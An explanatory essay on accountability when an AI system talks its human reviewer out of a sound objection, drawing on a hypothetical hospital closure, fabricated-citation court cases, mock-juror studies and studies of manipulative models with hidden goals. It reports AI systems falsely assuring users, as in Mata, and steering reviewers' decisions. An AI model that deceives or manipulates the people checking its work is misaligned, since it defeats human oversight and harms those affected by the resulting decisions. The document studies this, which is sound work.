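# Who is accountable when an AI system persuades the person meant to check it

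## What human review is for and how persuasion affects it

Human review of AI output, usually called human in the loop, means that a person must review or approve what an AI system has produced before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, police forces and government departments use it for decisions that could do serious harm, and lawmakers often require it. Some writing, such as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), uses the phrase more loosely to include people who give feedback or label data. The narrower sense is the one that matters for blame. The person who checks and signs is the reviewer, the organisation that uses the system for its own decisions is the deployer, and the company that builds the model or product is the developer.

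All this assumes that the reviewer can judge the system independently. This is less certain with a conversational system, because it can respond to her objections, and she may drop one that was right. If harm follows, it is not obvious who should be held accountable.

Suppose a hospital group runs two maternity units and cannot staff both. An analyst in its planning office reviews a report from an AI system, which recommends closing the smaller unit and estimates that nearly all the women affected could reach the other in under 30 minutes. The analyst knows the road, thinks the estimate is too low, and tells the system so. The system apologises for being unclear and adds a table of drive times from a dozen villages, but keeps its conclusion. When she objects again, this time about evening traffic, it apologises again, adds data on staffing and on results in larger units, and still recommends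 closure. She has three working days to review the whole report, and now has much more evidence to consider than when she began. She signs it, and the board adopts the plan, partly because a qualified person has reviewed it. The system's drive times were calculated for empty roads, and the following winter ambulance logs show evening journeys of about 50 minutes.

### Why organisations put a person there

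*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a policymaker might want a person involved in an automated decision. The most obvious is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and, when no reply came, began taking money from tax refunds and wages. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those made with a human reviewer. The gap suggests that review is worth having, even though many false accusations still got through. It is only a rough guide to what the reviewers added, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

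A reviewer can also bring in context that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates the risk of a treatment assuming that blood transfusions are available. This assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can correct for it. The analyst's knowledge of the road is this kind of context.

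Human review is also meant to make someone answerable for the decision. According to Crootof and colleagues, some reviewers really do decide and can fairly answer for the result. Others are there to show that somebody did something about the risk, or to absorb blame, a role for which they borrow the phrase "liability sponge". *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats the harsher charge that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then shirk accountability for the harm.

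A review can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. The analyst's signature gave the board someone to hold responsible, just as it would have if the figure had been right. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on Baum and Laux's distinction between having a person in the loop and having oversight. A person in the loop is a necessary step, without whom the process produces nothing. Oversight is the ability to correct what the process would otherwise produce, and someone who routinely approves everything provides none.

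### Inattention, automation bias and a doubt argued away

In the most familiar kind of review failure, the reviewer stops checking. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision is the strongest but slowest form of human control, and it turns into rubber-stamping once the volume of decisions rises.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. A reviewer with this bias may read every page, but she gives the recommendation more weight than the evidence for it deserves, perhaps because she saw it before forming her own view. The tendency is well known, and the EU AI Act tells human overseers to stay aware of it.

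The analyst was neither inattentive nor subject to automation bias. She examined the case and formed a correct doubt, but gave it up in the exchange that followed. An inattentive reviewer's log shows a few seconds per case, and a reviewer with automation bias may never raise an objection. The analyst's log contains two pointed objections and a lot of supporting data, and an auditor might well hold it up as a model for the rest of the office.

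Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models in *LAAF*. They distinguish ceremonial review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. They warn that substantive review decays into ceremonial review when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. By their description, the analyst's review was substantive, at least until she signed. Its weakness was that nearly all the evidence she questioned came from the system she was checking.

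So the obvious remedies may not prevent persuasion. A lighter caseload helps a reviewer who is skimming, and a warning about over-reliance might help one who defers too readily, but advice to ask more questions gives a persuasive system more chances to answer. Skimming, deference and persuasion will often occur together, since a tired analyst is presumably easier to persuade. Distinguishing them is still useful because trials have found that professionals can be persuaded even while they are checking.

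### What a conversation adds to a score

Much of the thinking about human review developed around systems that produce a number. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, explain why review of such systems could work. A tool that estimates the risk of reoffending does one narrow task with a known error rate. The police officer who reads the score does not have to check the calculation. She uses what she knows about the person and the wider context to decide whether the score makes sense.

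General-purpose AI produces the analysis itself, in the sort of prose a colleague would write. Relins and Birks argue that a reviewer can find a mistake in it only if she already knows the correct analysis, in which case she hardly needs the system, or works it out independently, which means redoing the work the system was supposed to save. They conclude that human-in-the-loop review of such work is incoherent.

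That seems too strong for the hospital case. The analyst needed only one evening drive time, not a redo of the whole report, and an ordinary route planner would have given her a decent estimate in a few minutes. The conversation made that check look unnecessary.

It could do this because a chatbot, unlike a score, can always reply to an objection. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) point out that a system can adjust its approach to what the user has just written, and that a long exchange can shift a view in steps too small to notice. Asking the system to explain itself helps less than one might expect. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning often left out the factors that had determined the answer. When the analyst asks where the 30 minutes came from, she may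 get a plausible story about the figure instead of its source.

A convincing answer isn't good evidence of a correct one either. Relins and Birks also cite Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The quality of a human colleague's argument is at least some guide to the quality of the conclusion, but a reviewer who judges a chatbot the same way is relying on a worse guide than she thinks.

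### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the use of communication to influence what someone believes or does, whether the reasons given are good or bad. El-Sayed and colleagues divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for herself. Philosophers also distinguish manipulation from coercion, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*. The analyst's case does not involve coercion, because nobody threatened the analyst.

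Many definitions of manipulation require intent, which makes them hard to apply to a language model. The definition by El-Sayed and colleagues depends on the output and its likely effect on the listener, so it can apply whether or not a model intends anything. They concede that the two kinds of persuasion are still hard to separate in practice. In the hospital case, for example, the staffing data in the system's second reply were true and relevant to the closure, but they didn't answer the question about evening traffic. The apology before the data may also have made a repeated claim seem like a corrected one.

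The best evidence so far suggests that counting the manipulative moves in a transcript does not reliably show whether the reviewer was manipulated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and a control group read information cards. The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. The participants came from crowd-working platforms, so the result may not carry over to professionals at work, but it is still a reason to doubt that a reviewer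 was unaffected just because the transcript shows no manipulative cues.

Akbulut and colleagues also separate process harm, which is the harm of undermining a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which follows if that person then decides badly. Honest persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to a bad outcome. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, and neither side knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Likewise, if every sentence the hospital's system wrote had been its best reading of good data, apart from one unnoticed flaw in the road data, the analyst would still have signed and the women would have faced the same drive.

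A hidden goal can make the problem worse. In an experiment reported in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), advisers with a hidden goal steered 65.4% of users' decisions, including a choice of strategy to pitch to a board. But a rule against manipulation, even if well enforced, would not apply to the honest version of the hospital case. A reviewer should also be open to persuasion, since some of her doubts will be mistaken.

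### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

People use "accountability" interchangeably with related terms, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information.

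Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame. Philosophers disagree about how closely it is tied to accountability. On one view, a person must be responsible for something before anyone can fairly hold her accountable for it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, contrasts this with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that someone can be accountable without being responsible, for example for what a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology did. Nissenbaum's view fits ordinary institutional life better, since a minister answers to parliament for mistakes by officials she has never met.

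Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. The law often assigns it regardless of personal fault. For example, a careful employer can owe damages for an employee's carelessness.

In the hospital case, the three could fall on different parties. The chair of the board might have to explain the closure to a public inquiry. The hospital group, as a legal body, might have to pay. An engineer at the developer might deserve the most blame, if one knew that the drive times assumed empty roads and didn't say so.

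Even accountability alone can fall on several people, since so many handled the decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways a forum can respond. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to answer for everyone, hold any member to account for the whole (which Bovens thinks is rarely fair), or judge each person by what she contributed, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor. A forum taking the last approach would examine what the analyst did with her doubt, while one that treated the organisation as a single actor might not consider her at all.

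### Control, knowledge and cost

Most arguments about who should answer for a persuaded reviewer turn out to rest on one of three tests.

One is control, meaning who could have changed the outcome. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person in the loop can fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The analyst could refuse to sign, so she had some power. She had three days, and little information about how the system had calculated its figures. It is harder to say whether she had the judgement, because she started with it and the conversation weakened it.

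The second test is what a party knew or should have known. The analyst knew of a specific reason to distrust the figure but no longer believed in it when she signed, so the result depends heavily on whether the test considers her actual belief at that moment or what a careful analyst would have believed. The hospital group and the developer could hardly have known about this road, but they could have known that systems of this kind sometimes talk reviewers out of sound objections.

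The third asks who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. A related rule of thumb in American negligence law, the Hand formula, treats a party as careless if it skipped a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Say that checking the drive time would have cost £150 of the analyst's time, that a doubted figure has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to serious harm, and that the harm would come to £1 million. Then *P* × *L* is £10,000, and she should have checked. Persuasion interferes with this sum in one particular place. The system's replies lowered the analyst's estimate of *P*, and they did nothing to *P* itself.

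The answer also depends on whether the analyst already suspects a particular figure. Suppose the report contained 60 figures and each would have cost £150 to check, or £9,000 in total. Suppose also that the developer could have made the system print the assumptions behind every figure for £600,000. If its customers produce 4,000 such reports, that comes to £150 a report. Before anyone has a doubt, the developer's change therefore costs one-sixtieth as much as checking every figure. Once the analyst suspects one figure, she can check it for £150, while the developer probably does not know that the report exists.

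Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, argues that this second moment misleads courts. The doctor, driver or loan officer closest to the harm often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the risks built into the system. Segal would put liability on whoever is best placed to observe and manage those risks across all the cases. This is a good argument about the 59 figures the analyst had no reason to question, but a weaker one about the figure she questioned twice.

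## The case for holding the professional who signs responsible

Professionals dealt with persuasive people long before AI systems existed, and their professions have rarely accepted "he convinced me" as an excuse. An auditor who accepts a finance director's explanation for missing stock without visiting the warehouse has not done the audit. Under International Standard on Auditing 580, management's written assurances are necessary evidence but not sufficient on their own. People who would hold a persuaded reviewer responsible want the same rule to apply to an AI system's assurances about its own work.

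### What the signature promises

The argument for holding the signer responsible begins with the licence. A state that licenses doctors or lawyers bars everyone else from the work, and licence-holders promise independent judgement in return. That promise matters because the people who depend on it usually can't check the work themselves. A patient who can't read her own brain scan relies on a doctor to look at it and object if something seems wrong. If the doctor signs only because the system's arguments won him over, she doesn't get the independent judgement he promised.

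If a disciplinary body accepted persuasion as an excuse, reviewers would also have less incentive to check carefully. A reviewer who had skimmed the output could type two or three objections, keep the transcript and claim that the replies had satisfied her. The body would struggle to tell her from someone who had seriously considered the question, and a reviewer who spent the afternoon checking would gain nothing by it. The excuse would be easiest to claim with the most persuasive systems, where an outside check matters most.

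None of this requires the reviewer to be the only one at fault. The claim is that being persuaded does not cancel her share.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have tested this view more than anyone, because AI systems sometimes invent court decisions or quotations and a judge can look them up. In 2024 the American Bar Association, the main national body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty towards the court, to their use of generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but she may not leave work that calls for professional judgement to the tool alone. The opinion is advisory, and courts and state bars enforce the duties.

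The first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), is also the closest to a case of a persuaded reviewer. A lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, and the AI Incident Database reproduces part of the chat. He asked whether one of the decisions ChatGPT had supplied was real, and ChatGPT said yes. When he asked for the source, it apologised for the confusion and replied that it had double-checked and that the decision was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two leading legal databases. He asked whether the others were fake and got the same assurance. Seven of the cases in the brief did not exist. The lawyer's questions were good, but he put them to the system he was supposed to be checking, when a search of either database would have settled the matter. The judge sanctioned two lawyers and their firm, and wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over what they file.

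Courts have since become less patient. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and wrote that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse. Her court, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text. It dropped the idea because the existing rules already required accurate filings, and lawyers promise that accuracy when they sign.

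*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), decided by a federal district court in North Carolina, shows how a court handles the excuse of good intentions. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with a 30-year career, was defending the department in a dispute over medication coverage. In December 2025 he accidentally saved another document over his draft brief, panicked and used an AI tool to catch up. He did not check the result before his assistant filed it. The plaintiff noticed that some quotations were not in the decisions cited. One citation gave a page number past the end of the decision.

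Renfer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and didn't mention that he had used AI. He admitted using it only under oath, when the judge went through the errors one by one. He said he had meant to check. The judge replied that invented authority is a foreseeable result of using these tools for legal analysis, so a lawyer who hands the research over to them takes on that risk. Excusing him because he hadn't checked would encourage others to be careless. The Justice Department reportedly fired Renfer the day after the hearing, and the court limited its sanction to a public reprimand because he had already lost so much.

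The judge also accepted that the legal arguments in Renfer's filings were valid. Renfer still faced discipline for signing unchecked work and being less than frank about it. A profession that judges reviewers on whether they checked the work can discipline a careless one before anyone is hurt.

Steven Howe, the lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), is easier to sympathise with. He had no disciplinary record in 40 years. A member of his staff produced the first draft of an appeal brief with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company behind Westlaw, and Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief cited real authorities, but it contained three invented quotations and misdescribed two decisions. Howe promptly admitted all this. The court gave him credit for candour but called his conduct "inexcusable", refused to pay him for the appeal and removed him from the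 case. It did not treat his six hours of work on the draft as checking the brief against the sources, and it added that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong even when a trusted supplier sells it.

The law firm Kegler Brown observes that courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026, though four invented cases were only part of a long record of misconduct. Sometimes the client bears the penalty. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that after a New York lawyer had filed false citations three times, a judge decided to enter default judgment against the company he was defending.

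Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. By late November 2026 his database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, including some brought by people without lawyers (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list kept by a barrister had reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases a month earlier (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). In the United States, decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which uses Charlotin's data.

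The worldwide quarterly figures have begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, which would make deterrence from sanctions a smaller factor at most. The counts also include only errors that someone noticed, and Elrod points out that the typical error has shifted from fake cases to false quotations from real ones, which are harder to spot.

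These cases support only a narrow rule, that a reviewer should be held responsible for skipping a quick, independent check. Most of the lawyers never checked the citations, so they weren't persuaded of anything. Citations are also unusually easy to check, because a lawyer can use a database separate from the AI to confirm within minutes whether a decision contains the quoted words. These courts have hardly faced the question of whether a reviewer should be held responsible when an AI argues her out of a difficult judgement and she has no database to consult.

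### When a doctor follows or rejects AI advice

A patient who sues for malpractice must generally show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, and that this caused the harm. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* describes the physician as the final decision-maker whatever the algorithm recommends, and warns that relying on it without independent judgement may increase liability. Signing has much the same effect as it does in law. In *Understanding AI's potential impact on clinician liability*, a radiologist and malpractice lawyer told Physician's Weekly that a doctor who issues an AI-drafted note under her own name is fully liable for its contents.

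Suppose a system recommends a higher dose of a drug than doctors normally give. A doctor who follows the advice departs from standard care and risks liability if the patient is harmed. If she ignores it and gives the usual dose, the traditional rule protects her, even if the higher dose would have worked better. Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* concluded that the safest way for doctors to use medical AI is to confirm what they already planned to do. On this account, liability encourages doctors to resist unusual advice, whether it is good or bad.

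That protection may not last, because as a tool becomes common and useful, patients and courts will expect a reasonable doctor to take account of it. The law professor David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that this will happen gradually and unevenly across specialties. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) uses a mathematical model to compare AI that helps to enforce the existing standard of care with AI whose advice becomes the standard. In the second case, a doctor needs a reason to disagree with the system. Disagreeing would still not be negligent merely because the system is more accurate than doctors on average, since the test is what was reasonable for this patient, given what the doctor could know.

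### What mock jurors punish

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. When the advice was standard, participants judged a doctor who accepted it less harshly than one who rejected it. When the advice was non-standard, rejecting it and giving standard care did not similarly reduce how harshly they judged the doctor. Tobia and colleagues concluded that liability was unlikely to discourage the use of AI and might even encourage it.

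In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how people judge radiologists who miss a diagnosis. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases, in which a patient sued a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Depending on their group, the 1,334 participants learned that the radiologist had used no AI, that the AI had also missed the abnormality, or that the AI had found it. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% found against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, a company that sells such systems. Participants blamed radiologists more in this case than when no AI was involved. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, this gave the radiologist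 little protection, according to the medical podcast Code & Cure.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), by the same research team, reports an experiment with 282 participants on whether the order of work matters. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, a scan of a suspected stroke patient. In both versions, the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist judged the scan normal, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. In one version the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other he read it first without the AI, then again with the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found that he had breached his duty after the single reading, compared with 53% after the double reading.

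For missed diagnoses, mock jurors seem to punish overriding a system that proves right more than following one that proves wrong. The 2025 experiment comes closest to testing this comparison. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable when he had agreed with the AI than when he had disagreed. But some of the extra blame may be reasonable. If software spotted the bleed, it was presumably visible, and a jury would draw the same conclusion if a colleague had spotted it. A radiologist who "agreed" with the AI may also have reached that view independently. Neither radiology study included a radiologist who acted on a false alarm, for instance by sending a healthy patient for surgery, or who gave up a correct reading because the system argued against it. The participants also read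 short summaries rather than hearing a trial with expert witnesses.

Even so, a modest difference could affect how reviewers behave. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the AI and thinks there is a probability *p* that it is right. If she overrides it and it was right, a jury finds against her with probability *O*. If she follows it and it was wrong, the probability is *F*. Her own legal risk is lower if she defers whenever

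$$p \times O > (1-p) \times F, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad p > \frac{F}{O+F}$$

If the two mistakes would do equal harm, deferring is better for the patient only when *p* is above 50%. If *O* is 72.9%, as in the 2025 experiment, and *F* is assumed to be 50%, deferring protects the radiologist better whenever *p* is above about 41%. A radiologist who gives the AI a 45% chance of being right would therefore serve her patient best by overriding it but protect herself best by deferring. If *O* is instead 53%, the figure from the double reading, the threshold rises to about 49% and the conflict nearly disappears. This calculation combines figures from two studies with a guess for *F* and assumes that every harmed patient sues, so only the direction of the effect means much.

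This result complicates the case for blaming the signer. Liability was meant to make reviewers independent, but it could make them more willing to give in to the AI, particularly when it offers fluent reasons. The effect depends on what the people judging the reviewer consider. Telling mock jurors the AI's error rate also reduced the blame, probably because it gave them a reason why a sensible radiologist might disagree with it. If a disciplinary body asks how the reviewer checked, as the judge did with Renfer, she has less to gain by agreeing with the machine. Focusing on how she checked is harder in a malpractice case, because it begins after someone has been hurt and everyone knows who was right.

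Liability may also keep doctors from consulting AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports that, contrary to what one might expect, Tinglong Dai's modelling found doctors use AI least when they are unsure how to treat a patient.

### A fair chance to do better

The main objection is about fairness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that it is wrong to punish people who lacked the capacity or a fair opportunity to do as the law required. A persuaded reviewer may seem to be in that position, because being talked out of a sound doubt feels the same as being corrected about a mistaken one. In Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors*, the management scholar Shefali Patil similarly complains that doctors must perfectly interpret a technology that its own creators can't fully explain. If the reviewer had little real control, blaming her may only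 make her what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system.

The usual reply is that a professional can always decline to sign, even if she can't prove the system wrong. If she says she isn't satisfied, the decision stops or goes to someone else. This is a good reply when the problem is pressure. A reviewer with a tight deadline and an impatient manager may face consequences for refusing, but licensing exists partly to ensure that professionals accept those consequences.

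The argument that a professional could have refused to sign works less well when the system has persuaded her, because someone who has lost her doubt sees no reason to refuse. But she can still be responsible for a belief she now holds sincerely if, while she still had the doubt, she chose to settle it by asking the system when she could easily have asked someone else. We blame a drunk driver who can no longer steer for a similar reason: he chose to drink when he knew he had to drive. The lawyer in *Mata* is a good example. Most of this case for blame fails, however, unless the professional knew, or should have known, that the system's reassurance was poor evidence, and had another check within reach.

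Courts have partly accepted the fairness objection, mostly when setting the penalty. In a Kansas patent case, a junior lawyer's superiors told him to make limited edits to a filing that drew on a colleague's ChatGPT research, but not to carry out a "substantive review". The judge agreed that they had put him in an "untenable position" but still faulted him because a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the errors, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. A Delaware magistrate judge was more lenient, making only two of the three lawyers who had breached the rules pay $3,000 sanctions, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third said the brief had reached him at the last minute, but took responsibility for it anyway.

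### The analyst's signature

The case for holding the hospital analyst responsible is less obvious than it is for a doctor or a lawyer. Planning analysts often have no licence and answer to no professional body, so the argument from the licence may not apply to her. The argument from reliance still applies, because the board took her signature to mean that someone competent had examined the plan and was satisfied with it.

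The professional's strongest defence is that she questioned the drive time twice and received what looked like serious answers. But she objected the second time because she still had doubts after the first reply, and she should have checked a route planner then. On this view, she is responsible for the drive time, but not for an error in a figure she had no reason to suspect.

She also had more choices than signing or refusing. Auditors who can't confirm part of a company's accounts can issue a qualified opinion, which approves the rest and identifies the gap. The analyst could have signed and noted that she had been unable to confirm the evening journey times. The board might have closed the unit anyway, but it would have known that those times were unconfirmed.

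Suppose she had refused to sign, the smaller unit had stayed open, and a birth there had gone badly because too few staff were on duty. The file would contain a detailed recommendation to close the unit, with staffing data, and the name of the one person who stopped it. If she signs and the closure goes wrong, the file shows that the system and a qualified reviewer agreed. An analyst who sees that signing exposes her to less blame may be more willing to accept the system's second apology. To remove that incentive, an inquiry would have to ask her in either case what she did, outside the conversation, to find out how long the drive takes.

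## The case for holding the organisation responsible

If an inquiry asked the hospital analyst why she hadn't checked the drive time elsewhere, she could fairly answer that her managers gave her three days for the whole report. Suppose it contained 60 figures and each took an hour on average to check against another source. In three working days, or about 22 hours, she could have checked 22 figures if she did nothing else. By setting that deadline, the hospital group had already decided, perhaps without noticing, that nearly two-thirds of the figures would go unchecked.

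The case for holding the deployer responsible rests on the decisions it makes. The deployer chooses whether to use a system and which one, and it sets the caseload and the deadline. Its managers decide whether to thank a reviewer who overrides the system or ask her why the project is late. The deployer also keeps the savings, which usually depend on the reviewer spending much less time than she would need to do the work herself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that oversight should be a joint effort, but that nearly all of the burden now falls on users, because companies tell them to double-check the output without giving them the means to do so. The EU AI Act places legal duties on deployers for some of these matters.

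Another reason to hold the deployer responsible is that it may be the only party able to discover that the system is talking its reviewers out of valid objections. The analyst sees only her own conversations with the system, but her employer can look across hundreds. If its analysts nearly always drop their objections after the system's second reply, managers could recheck some of those objections and find out how many were right.

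### How employers answer for their staff

If a hospital porter carelessly runs a trolley into a visitor, the visitor can claim damages from the hospital, even if it trained him well and he had never hurt anyone before. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The usual justification is that the employer benefits from the work, can insure against accidents and is well placed to prevent them. An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness, such as giving the porter a trolley with broken brakes.

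Vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have done something wrong. If a court decided that any reasonable analyst would have accepted the AI system's answers, it would not find the analyst at fault, and the hospital group would not be vicariously liable. The more convincing the system, the weaker a vicarious liability claim becomes. An injured patient would then have to show that the group itself was careless, perhaps because it ignored signs that its analysts gave in too easily. The patient might struggle to prove that without access to the group's records.

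Legislators could close this gap by making a deployer answer for an AI system's mistakes as it does for a junior employee's. They would still need a test of what counts as a mistake, since employers aren't liable for every piece of advice that turns out badly. One possible test is what a competent person doing the same work would have done; a competent transport planner, for example, would not have estimated evening journeys from empty roads.

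### Elish's moral crumple zone

An organisation can pay the damages and still let its staff take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person operating an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. The backup pipes could not supply water because someone had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed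 this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse but objects to blaming them alone, because managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Other people had designed a control room that hid information the operators needed.

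Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and she doesn't think every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer and its software. The public learned of those accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had assigned fault. Elish suspects that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

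The hospital analyst had more room to act than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had days instead of minutes, and she could have opened a route planner. But she may be even easier to blame, because the transcript shows that she had the right doubt and signed anyway. The decision to give her three days may be recorded only in a budget line, or not at all.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

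Elish describes how an operator ends up with the blame after an accident. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments set up this shift of blame in advance when they require human review. He examined 41 policy documents, including data protection laws and the manuals for tools that score criminal defendants. Some policies restrict decisions made by software alone. Others stress that staff may depart from the software's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" human input, but none of these defines the term.

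Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. In the experiments he cites, people followed bad advice, and when they overrode an algorithm they often made the decision worse. Explanations didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Most of this research involved scores and predictions, so it provides little direct evidence about conversation. Still, the finding about explanations gives reason to worry that a reviewer who can question a chatbot won't be any better protected against its mistakes.

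Green also argues that when people believe human review works, officials can adopt a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence. If it is allowed to, the court needed to decide whether it was accurate and fair enough, and the judge's discretion didn't settle that.

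A case in Detroit shows how reviewers can be blamed for an AI system's error. Police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigation. The police chief called the investigation "sloppy" and said facial recognition had not failed. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline, yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system at all.

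Green would require institutions to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. The more a decision depends on weighing conflicting goals in a particular case, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. The agency would also have to show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could oversee this system, starting with laboratory tests on ordinary people and then on practitioners. It would also have to keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

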